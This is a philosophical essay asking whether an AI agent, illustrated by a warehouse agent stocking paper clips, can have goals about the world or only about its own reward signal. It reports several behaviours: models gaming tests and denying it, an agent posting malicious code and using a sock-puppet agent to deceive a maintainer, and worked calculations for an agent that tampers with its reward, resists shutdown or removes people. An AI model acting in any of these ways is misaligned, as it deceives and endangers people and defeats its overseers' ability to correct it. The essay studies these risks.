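Pretraining favours whatever helps the network predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can sometimes produce internal states that are about more than text. For example, people can describe an empty shelf in many ways. A network that represents the fact that the shelf is empty can predict how these descriptions continue with fewer parameters than one that memorises each description, so training pushes the network towards representing that fact.

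Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that its internal activity recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece, or held the opponent's. When they altered the record for one square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a stock report doesn't determine what is on the shelves. If a clerk writes 500 when there are 430 boxes, 500 will probably also appear on the next page, and a network that predicts this will score better than one that predicts the true figure. Tracking the boxes in a novel helps prediction as much as tracking real ones. Pretraining therefore seems to favour states that track what a text describes, whether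 or not the description is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to ground states in the world only in limited domains. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that researchers running experiments of this type may be able to read out information that the network does not use.

Preference tuning changes the standard of success. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. If the raters judge accuracy, an answer's success depends on how things are in the world, and training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such states meet the selection condition, even in a model that still makes mistakes.

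In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd for a marginal procedure after pretraining to give a model meaning, when pretraining had already made the model impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate matters, since many simple animals have states that are about the world and a very impressive system might have none.

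Reinforcement learning on tasks can base the reward on a result instead of a rater's opinion. Suppose developers train the model in a simulated warehouse, rewarding it for keeping the simulated stock near 500. This strengthens states that track the simulated stock, which is a number in a database. Training would favour states because they track real boxes only if the reward depended on real deliveries.

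Giving a language model a robot body doesn't remove this requirement. SayCan used a language model to break spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot contributed nothing to what the model's states were about. They take a different view of robots whose networks learn from the results of their movements.

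The warehouse agent presents a further difficulty, because nobody trained it to keep 500 boxes of paper clips in stock, and it got that task from a sentence in its instructions. Millikan's example of bee dances suggests a solution. A dance can be about a spot that no bee has danced about before, because evolution selected the whole system by which bees turn dances into directions of flight. Similarly, training may have selected a general ability to turn instructions into states that guide the agent towards whatever the instructions describe. A new instruction could then produce a state about something new, provided that earlier training had connected the word "box" to boxes. That connection may be inexact, since Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states could track features of the world that match no human concept.

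### The world or people's beliefs about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics to language models. It concludes instead that a pretrained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what people believe.

Suppose most raters think a certain supplier's boxes hold 100 paper clips each, when they actually hold 80. They will rate the answer "100" above the correct answer, "80". Training therefore favors what raters believe wherever it differs from the facts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related worry that, because people can change the training text and the ratings as they like, nothing guarantees that the model's states stay connected to the world.

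A defender can reply that the raters are right about most ordinary things and hold these beliefs because of the facts. Children also learn about horses from adults who correct them, and nobody concludes that children have thoughts only about what adults believe. The question of which link in a causal chain a state is about arises even for Dretske's bacteria, which follow a magnetic field to water that suits them, since their internal state could be about the field or the water. The ICML challenge also has less force where raters play no part, as when a program tests the model's code and rewards the model for passing. The reward then depends on what the code does, whatever anybody believes. But such tests help to ground states about code, and the agent's supposed goal is about boxes.

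The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent in worldly matters, at least in understanding them, without having states directed at the world. So a sceptic who uses the paper to show that the agent has no goal about boxes can't also use it to show that the agent will be bad at getting boxes.

Cojocariu (2026) objects more broadly in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that teleosemantics works for frogs but not for language models. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so the world selects the frog's states according to the frog's own needs. Training selects a language model for producing suitable text, and the model has contact with the world only through its raters.

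Cojocariu also distinguishes between an internal state that has causes in the world and one that is connected to the world now. The cells in the frog's eye respond to a fly and stop when it leaves. Real fires are remote causes of a model's states about fire, but no fire was present when the model acquired them. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where going outside would kill them. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air, and its associations begin to shift only when developers train it on the settlers' writing.

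This example works best against a model that has no information about where it is. The settlers could tell it, and a capable model would probably take that into account without further training. The warehouse agent receives this kind of information all the time. When staff scan 70 boxes out of the building, its stock number falls and its internal states change. It therefore has an ongoing connection to the boxes, though a much narrower one than the frog has to the fly. But it doesn't need the boxes as the frog needs the fly. If that is what disqualifies it, Cojocariu's case rests on the enactive view that only living things have anything at stake.

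### Names passed along a chain

Causal-historical theories don't require selection. In lectures from 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Somebody who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use his name to refer to him, because his parents gave him that name and each speaker passed it on to the next.

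Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about general words. He imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. The inhabitants might have the same thoughts and sensations as people on Earth, but their word "water" would refer to their own liquid. What goes on in speakers' heads therefore doesn't settle what their words refer to, a view philosophers call externalism.

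Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A model learns only from text, but people produced that text while dealing with the things it mentions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer. If they are right, the warehouse agent can refer to boxes because it got the word "box" from people who were referring to boxes.

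However, Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions settle which of many possible meanings an expression has, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. If so, language models don't meet Kripke's condition, and the chain doesn't extend to their use of names.

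Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever offer a way around this in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think philosophers have modeled externalist theories too closely on human beings, and they propose replacing the specifically human requirements with more general ones that a machine could also meet. For example, one might drop the requirement that a speaker intend to use "box" as others do, and require only some process that keeps the model's use in line with other people's. Pretraining is such a process, since it corrects the network whenever its predictions differ from what people wrote.

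In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam himself imagined a machine that could hold a convincing conversation about apples but could not perceive them. He granted that it was causally connected to apples through its programmers, but he thought this connection too weak for its words to refer to them, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if every apple disappeared. A chatbot with no access to current information is in a similar position. The warehouse agent is different because it would order more boxes if the existing ones disappeared and the staff recorded the loss. Its words also have effects beyond conversation, since a lorry brings boxes when it sends an order.

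In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), on his blog Skywritings, Harnad rejects the idea of grounding through other people because, he says, grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He accepts that people learn most words through other words, and he reports a finding that about 1,000 words can define all the others in a dictionary. But a learner must already have connected those words to the world directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they stand for. Blind people understand what sighted people tell them about colour by drawing on their own direct experience of other things, but a language model has no experience to draw on.

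The chain behind the agent's word "box" does end in direct contact, because it leads back to people who stack boxes. Harnad requires the speaker to have that contact. This makes sense if the question is whether the word means anything *to* the agent, as he puts it, but it is less obviously necessary for the word to refer. Kripke's example doesn't refute Harnad, though, because someone who has only heard of Feynman has met other people and can connect the word "person" to them. Nobody had a clear case of a speaker with no directly grounded words before language models, so the older examples can't settle whether such a speaker's words refer.

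### From a word to a goal

Even if the agent's word "box" refers to boxes, the agent may not have a goal. A model can write that cardboard boxes burn easily without aiming at anything. A delivery note and an order form may both contain the line "70 boxes of paper clips". If only 60 boxes arrive, the note is inaccurate and the order is unfulfilled. In Shea's terms, a state that works like the note is descriptive, and one that works like the order is directive. A goal with content has to be directive, so besides referring to something, it must guide the system towards the outcome that would satisfy it.

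The states that Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues found in a coding model look directive, since they formed before an action and affected what the model did next. But the evidence about models in general is mixed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find strong evidence that language models represent the world, as several leading theories define representation. They say that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

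Butlin argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. He begins with a problem for Dretske's account of action. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training made those patterns cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for acting, but it doesn't pursue anything.

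AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, an output changes the system's next situation, and the feedback is only a score. To do well, the system has to learn which outputs lead to better situations later.

Imagine a simple reinforcement learner that can either send the owner a cheerful message or place an order. The message earns a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. The order earns nothing at first, but it allows the system to receive a delivery at the next step, which earns 1. Let later rewards count for 0.9 of their value per step. As the system learns, its estimates approach

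Q(message) = 0.2

Q(order) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

where Q is the total reward it can expect after an action. The system comes to prefer ordering because of what ordering leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he holds that only systems whose learning is sensitive to such later effects are agents with goals. They remain agents after developers stop their training, because this learning still explains what they do.

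A model that has only been pretrained doesn't qualify, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. The software that runs the model afterwards feeds each output back in, but the model never learned to use this.

Butlin says little about models that developers train in both ways, and whether these models have goals depends on the details of their training. In simple preference tuning, the model answers a question and gets a score, and its answer doesn't affect the next question. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model is like a gambler learning which slot machine pays best. Butlin denies that systems built for such problems are generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation. But if each token counts as an output, every token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the model can learn to choose early tokens that lead to a high-scoring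 answer. The case is clearer for a model rewarded at the end of a long task with tools, which has goals by Butlin's standard because its commands change what it sees next.

Much of the warehouse agent's behaviour could still come from imitation. Butlin thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what it does. The warehouse agent might begin its letters politely because people do, and chase late deliveries because chasing them earned rewards, in which case only the chasing would be done for a goal.

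Butlin's account doesn't show that this goal is about boxes. He describes a standard for judging the behaviour of a whole system, and says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In reinforcement learning, that standard is reward, which may or may not depend on boxes.

### The verdicts on one agent

Suppose the warehouse agent learned first from text, then from raters' preferences, and finally from rewards for completing long office tasks in simulation. The theories then have these implications.

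| Account | Are its states or words about boxes? | Does it have a goal about boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if tuning for accuracy favoured states that track facts about boxes | Possibly, if one of these states is also directive |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | No, they are about word patterns and people's beliefs | No, but the agent may still be competent |
| Cojocariu | No, because only the raters have contact with the world | No |
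| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its word "box" may well refer to boxes | Reference alone doesn't settle this |
| Harnad | No, unless it can recognise and handle some things directly | No |
| Butlin | His account doesn't cover this | It has goals, but they may not be about boxes |

Some of these verdicts depend on a system's history, which need not affect what the system does. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random settings happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They conclude that its states would be about nothing, because no training selected them. Butlin similarly holds that a reinforcement learner is an agent but that a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything it does is not.

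If the owner connected the accidental network to the warehouse software, it would order the same boxes and write the same letters as the trained agent, and respond the same way to an attempt to switch it off. Learning that its states had no content would not make the owner any safer. Training history is still useful evidence, because nobody can yet predict everything a network will do by inspecting its settings. Knowing what the developers rewarded gives the owner some idea of what the agent will steer towards when the supplier fails.

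## Whether an AI would pursue things in the world or its own input signals

Suppose that full shelves and a stock number of 500 always went together during the warehouse agent's training. The developers could not reward it for one without rewarding it for the other, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the agent will pursue. The full shelves are the distal target, which is out in the world, and the number is the proximal target, the signal at the agent's own input that normally accompanies full shelves. A sceptic might find it reassuring if the agent pursued the number, since an agent that only tries to read "500" doesn't sound dangerous.

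### Magnetic north or mud without oxygen

Philosophers call this the distality problem, and Dretske's magnetic bacteria are the standard example. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the low-oxygen mud they need to survive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death.

It is hard to say whether a bacterium that follows the bar magnet has made a mistake. If its internal magnets are for indicating oxygen-free mud, they gave a false signal. If they are for indicating the local magnetic field, they worked correctly and the bacterium was unlucky. Its evolutionary history doesn't settle which function they have, because its ancestors found the mud by following the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same question arises about people. Someone who looks at a chair across the room sees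 a solid object and not a pattern of light on the retina, or they wouldn't try to sit on it. A theory of mental content has to explain why their perception is about the chair and not the light.

Dretske's own solution was to require more ways of detecting the same thing. A bacterium that could also sense light would have two signs of the mud, but its inner state might then be about "magnetic north or dim light". If a creature can keep learning new signs, there is no fixed list of signals for its state to be about, so Dretske concluded that the state must be about the thing they all indicate. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list does become fixed. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for content, though he kept it for content that explains behaviour.

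Millikan decides what an internal state is about by looking at what the user of that state needs. Light reflected from a fly doesn't feed a frog, and neither does an image on its retina, so the frog's state is about food. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's state is about mud without oxygen, because a magnetic field doesn't keep it alive. But the frog's ancestors also needed the light and the image to catch flies, and it isn't clear that Millikan's theory rules these out as what the state is about.

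Karen Neander's rule is that a state represents the end and not the means. Evolution favoured frogs that responded to light because this was a means of responding to flies, and not the other way round, so the frog's state represents flies rather than light. However, Neander also requires that the thing represented be able to cause the state. A lack of oxygen has no effect on the bacterium's internal magnet, so her theory seems to imply that the bacterium represents the magnetic field, and that the one following the bar magnet made no mistake.

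Another approach relies on perceptual constancy. When a friend walks away down a street, the image on your retina shrinks, but your friend still looks the same size. Your visual system combines the size of the image with cues about distance to estimate your friend's size, and that estimate stays fixed while the signals change. Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), treats such constancies as what distinguishes perception of the world from mere sensitivity to a stimulus. The bacterium has nothing comparable, and neither did MCAS, the Boeing system that relied on a single faulty vane.

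### Boxes or the inventory number

The warehouse agent has only one direct sign of the boxes, but it also reads messages. If a scanner started counting every delivery twice, the number would rise by 140 when the supplier's invoice listed 70 boxes. An agent that worked out that only 70 boxes had arrived, and ordered more although the number looked high enough, would have something like perceptual constancy. This would be fair evidence that it was steering towards boxes. Describing its target as "boxes" takes no more words when the agent takes new kinds of evidence into account. One could still describe the target as a complicated pattern of numbers and invoices, but that description would get longer with each new kind of evidence.

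Millikan's approach gives a less reassuring answer. Light doesn't feed a frog, but if developers trained the agent with a reward calculated from the stock number, a false reading of 500 would have strengthened its behaviour as much as a true one. In this respect the number is more like the fly than the light. Neander's rule favours boxes only if selection favoured responding to the number as a means of responding to boxes, and a simulated warehouse has no boxes.

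The owner could try to find out by letting the agent edit the inventory record. An agent that wants boxes would edit the record only to correct errors, while one that wants the number could type in 500 and stop ordering. The test isn't conclusive, though, because an agent that wanted the number might leave the record alone for now if it expected the owner to check the shelves.

### The delusion box

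In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau model this choice mathematically. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to alter what it observes. At first the box changes nothing. The agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a computer program could produce.

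One of them maximises reward, which arrives as part of what it observes and lies between 0 and 1. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Doing without it is worth at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

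because even if there is no box, the agent can't earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.8 by honest work will switch by the time it is about 83% sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result programs the box to display that result, if doing so is quicker than achieving it. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it can learn nothing about its surroundings from observations it has written itself.

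These results depend heavily on how Ring and Orseau define the agents. Every goal is a function of what the agent observes, so an agent that controls its observations can fully achieve its goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a different design, in which the agent applies its goal to its model of the world. ("Wireheading" means getting reward by interfering with the reward signal, as if by a wire into the brain.) A warehouse agent built this way would predict that typing in 500 leaves the shelves half empty, and score that plan low. The design needs an accurate model, but so does almost everything else an agent might do, and an inaccurate model can cause worse problems than wireheading.

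The harder question is how to give a goal of this kind to a system that learns what to pursue from rewards.

### Two explanations of the same reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to infer its goal from its rewards. In the main example, a box displays a number that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its rewards with a distal model, in which they equal the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which they equal the number the camera reads. Both models fit all the past data equally well.

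They come apart if the agent holds a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The proximal model predicts a reward of 1, and the distal model predicts whatever the box displays. Suppose the agent thinks the two models are equally likely, and that the test costs 1 unit of reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can earn an extra 0.2 on each of the 999 steps that remain, for example by moving from 0.8 to 1. If the distal model is true, it goes back to work with nothing lost but the cost of the test. The expected net gain is

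0.5 × 0.2 × 999 − 1 = 98.9

or about 99 units. The test would be worthwhile even if the agent gave the proximal model a probability of only 1%, since the gain would still be about 2 units before the cost. An agent that cared only about the next nine steps wouldn't bother, because it could expect to gain just 0.9. Limiting how far ahead an agent looks is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, along with training it to imitate people, though they have concerns about all the remedies they examine.

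The test will almost certainly show that the paper works, because the agent receives its reward through the camera, whatever that reward was meant to represent. In their words, an agent may conclude that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself", and no observation can refute this.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
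2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models against each other is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game if winning is possible.

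The assumption about bias is disputable for language models. They learn from human writing, in which people who run warehouses care about stock and seldom about the digits on a screen, so they might start with a strong preference for the distal reading. However, given the figures above, only a very strong bias would make the test unattractive.

How much an agent risks by testing depends partly on its owner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner notices the test and switches the agent off for good. The agent would then lose about 800 units of ordinary reward, so its expected loss is about 160, more than it could gain from the test. Supervision can therefore deter an agent that pursues its own signal, at least while the supervisors are likely enough to catch it.

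Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about what an agent can achieve is weak for a system with only a few permitted actions. Internet access would open up many more. The assumption about winning is safest for games like chess, where both sides start with equal pieces, and less safe when people want to switch off a computer, since they usually start with a large advantage.

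### Whether reward is the target

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AIXI before Ring and Orseau did. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued more broadly that nobody knows how to train a system to pursue particular things in the environment, rather than fairly shallow functions of its inputs and rewards, because a training program has access only to the system's inputs, its outputs and a score. He allowed that a system might come to care about outside things by accident, as humans did.

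Yudkowsky's view is close to the embodiment argument. He agrees with the sceptics that training on signals does not reliably produce a goal about paper clips, but he thinks this makes the system more dangerous, because developers can't give it the goals they want it to have.

Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained system pursues its reward at all. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from what reward does during training. In a simple version of the methods that developers use on language models, the training program changes the network's settings θ after each action by

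Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's settings to make that action more likely. R is the reward, and α is a small number that sets how fast the network learns. The reward only determines how far the settings move, so the network need not observe, predict or represent it.

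If the warehouse agent earned its rewards by ordering boxes, the update strengthened whatever inside it led to ordering, which might have been a concern with boxes. If it never edited the stock record during training, no reward strengthened editing. An agent that cares about boxes can also foresee that editing the record would leave the shelves empty, and decide against it for that reason. Similarly, someone may refuse to try a drug even though they know it would feel better than anything else in their life.

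Turner argues convincingly that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal and plans accordingly, and a network trained by the formula above might be nothing like that. But Turner doesn't show that training can't produce a reward-seeker. If the agent edits the record once and gets a reward for it, the formula strengthens editing. Developers also train models on thousands of tasks with different graders. A habit of working out what the grader will accept helps with all of these tasks, while caring about boxes helps with very few.

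A system could also end up with neither target, like the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place. After training, a model normally gets no reward, so if it still seeks scores, it must be pursuing something that resembled reward in training, such as a passed test.

### How often current models go for the score

NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" when models in training settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers now use it for similar behaviour in finished models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents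 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Some of this cheating is not signal-seeking. Faisal explains that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent was careless or ruthless, but it did free up the space. The rates are therefore too broad to measure how often models pursue a signal instead of the actual goal. The enormous differences between models are more informative, because they suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

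Cheating on cybersecurity tests is closer to what Cohen and colleagues describe. In such a test, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters that proves it succeeded. A model can cheat by looking up the string without breaking in. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models in July 2026, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and relays the institute's caution that cheating needn't involve a humanlike intention to deceive.

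The security company Dreadnode tested whether models cheat because they don't understand that looking up the answer is against the rules. It gave 22 models the same 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the models cheated 33.0% of the time at first, but only 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Misunderstanding, or at least the lack of a clear rule, therefore probably explains much of the cheating but not all of it. Four models cheated more when told not to. Models also searched the web less and probed the testing system more. One would expect this switch from a blocked route to an open one if passing the test was a functional goal.

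The best-known case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI agents exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity test. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) classifies it as reward hacking.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, thinks such behaviour could lead to disaster. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that the warning rests on two concerns, that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders to work only for the next few generations of models, and that he gives no single current approach better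 than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

The evidence shows that competent systems sometimes sacrifice actual success to pursue a sign of it, but it doesn't settle whether any of these models wants reward. A model that copies an answer may be pursuing the score, following a habit that training rewarded, or trying to please a user who it thinks will never check.

### Whether an agent that wants only its signal is harmless

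If the warehouse agent typed 500 into the stock record, it would have achieved its goal and have no reason to order more paper clips. But in a few days a customer would complain, and the owner would look at the shelves, correct the record and probably switch the agent off. If the agent could foresee this, it would have a reason to prevent it.

Ring and Orseau reach this conclusion in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment rewrite the agent's program. They consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always sets the signal to 0. The reward-seeker uses the delusion box to keep its reward at 1, which it can do only while its program stays intact. It therefore gets full reward exactly when it survives, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is survival. It can fix the reward without changing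 its other observations, so it can still watch for threats.

The agent whose goal is to observe a certain result is in a more difficult position because it has to replace its view of the world with a false one. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. These options would affect people nearby very differently. They also show that in some environments an agent whose goal is survival stops exploring altogether, because trying something new might be fatal.

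Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. They argue that such an agent can always make its reward a little more secure, for instance by using more energy to protect it or by removing people who might interfere.

How much this matters to the agent depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it has fixed its reward at 1 per step and cares about the next 999 steps. At each step there is some chance that a person restores the true reading, after which the agent earns nothing. If that chance is 1%, the agent can expect about 99 units of reward. If it can cut the chance to 0.01%, it can expect about 951, so it has a strong reason to get people out of the way. Cutting the chance again, to 0.001%, would raise the total only to 994. If the agent could do this only by force, with a 5% risk of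 failing and losing everything at once, it could expect 0.95 × 994, or about 944, which is less than the 951 it could expect if it left people alone.

An agent that cares about the next 100,000 steps, however, does better by using force, which is worth about 60,000 units, than by leaving people alone, which is worth about 10,000. So an agent that wants only its signal won't necessarily try to control everything that could affect it. It may leave people alone if it looks only a short way ahead, if its signal is already fairly safe, or if it would probably lose a fight. But none of these conditions follows from wanting a signal, and they would restrain an agent that wanted boxes in much the same way.

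An agent that wanted a signal would be easier for its owner to satisfy than one that wanted as many paper clips as possible. The owner could offer it a permanent reading of 500 in return for good behaviour, which would take almost no resources to provide. However, the agent would have to trust the owner to keep the bargain, and an owner who needs the shelves filled has an obvious motive to break it.

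The sceptic also overlooks where the signals come from. The stock number is in a database on a machine that needs electricity, in a building that other people have keys to. To keep the number at 500 against those people's wishes, the agent has to influence them or the machines involved, and it doesn't need to know what a paper clip is to do that. Christiano's definition of a takeover, as Wells (2026) reports it in *Driverless*, also doesn't depend on what the systems want. He means a situation in which AI systems are "pursuing goals" and running things, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

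Christiano also described a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a difficult challenge. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code to a public software site, where the software's maintainer was an obstacle. The agent tried to hide what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the change was reasonable. The first agent may have been trying to solve the challenge or only to have it counted as solved, but the maintainer faced the same deception either way.

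## Whether unclear goal content makes an AI safer or less predictable

There may be no fact that settles whether the warehouse agent's goal is boxes, the stock number or something else. Its training rewards and everything it has done since are consistent with several goals. A sceptic might find this reassuring, reasoning that an agent can maximise only something definite, so without a definite goal the paper clip scenario can't arise.

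The same premise also supports the worry that the agent will be unpredictable. It will still do something in situations unlike any in its training, because the network turns any input into an output. If no description of its goal is correct, nobody can use one to predict what the agent will do or to check that it has taken an instruction as intended.

Which argument is better depends on what is unclear. The goal's content may be indeterminate, so that the facts don't settle which of several things it is about. The content may be definite but match no human concept. Or the agent's behaviour may be erratic, so that it doesn't steer towards any one outcome for long. I think only erratic behaviour gives much support to the sceptic's argument.

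### Rabbits and sums

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" also fit. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that rival translations can fit everything the speakers say and do, provided the translations of other words are adjusted to match, and that no further fact makes one of them right. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies this to systems like ChatGPT, arguing that taking part in a conversation doesn't show that a system has the concepts its users have in mind.

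Quine's kind of indeterminacy makes no practical difference to the warehouse owner. An agent that wants 500 boxes places the same orders as one that wants 500 complete sets of undetached box parts, and it has the same reason to resist being switched off. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) treats an image classifier whose "wolf" label turned out to track snow as an example of Quine's problem. But the classifier's problem was more practical, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose it, while no photograph could show whether a label means "wolf" or "undetached wolf parts".

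Saul Kripke drew a related puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit both rules. They could recite their rule, but its words would need interpreting too. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws the lesson that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. Its example is a machine that is told to maximise the paper clips in its collection and decides to steal some.

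Kripke's sceptic argues that past answers are too few to settle what a person meant, and that even a complete list of what they would answer to every possible sum wouldn't settle it, because people make mistakes and the list doesn't mark them. Similarly, the warehouse agent's settings, together with some chance, determine what it will do if the stock number ever reads minus 40. It may be unsettled whether the agent would then be pursuing its goal or making a mistake, but the action would affect the owner either way.

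### A definite goal in nobody's language

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data into an AI system, which identifies a cause. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of that cause. These may have something in common that no human word or phrase captures.

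Translation might fail here because no human concept has the same content. The methods that Quine and Donald Davidson described also depend on the speaker having beliefs and desires, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that AI systems have them. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a human concept that plays a corresponding role. For instance, someone who hears "ouch" can treat it as the report "I am in pain", although the two expressions differ in content.

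An alien goal doesn't make an AI safer, since the AI could pursue it as steadily as any other. Its main effect is to make the AI harder to instruct. In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that an AI can't have exactly this law unless it has the concepts of injury and harm. Its nearest concept might match "harm" in every case its developers checked but differ in some they never considered. They don't think this makes the law hopeless. They suggest checking whether the alien concept depends on facts about human flourishing, but don't explain how to do this.

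### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

Quine and Kripke argued about words. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something similar about goals. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores its actions, and a planner p, which turns that score into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose that ordering boxes scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0:

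- A perfect maximiser of the score orders boxes, because 1 is more than 0.
- A perfect minimiser of the negative score also orders boxes, because −1 is less than 0.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a strange enough planner, such as one that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Watching for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict every action perfectly, and even that observer can't determine the goal.

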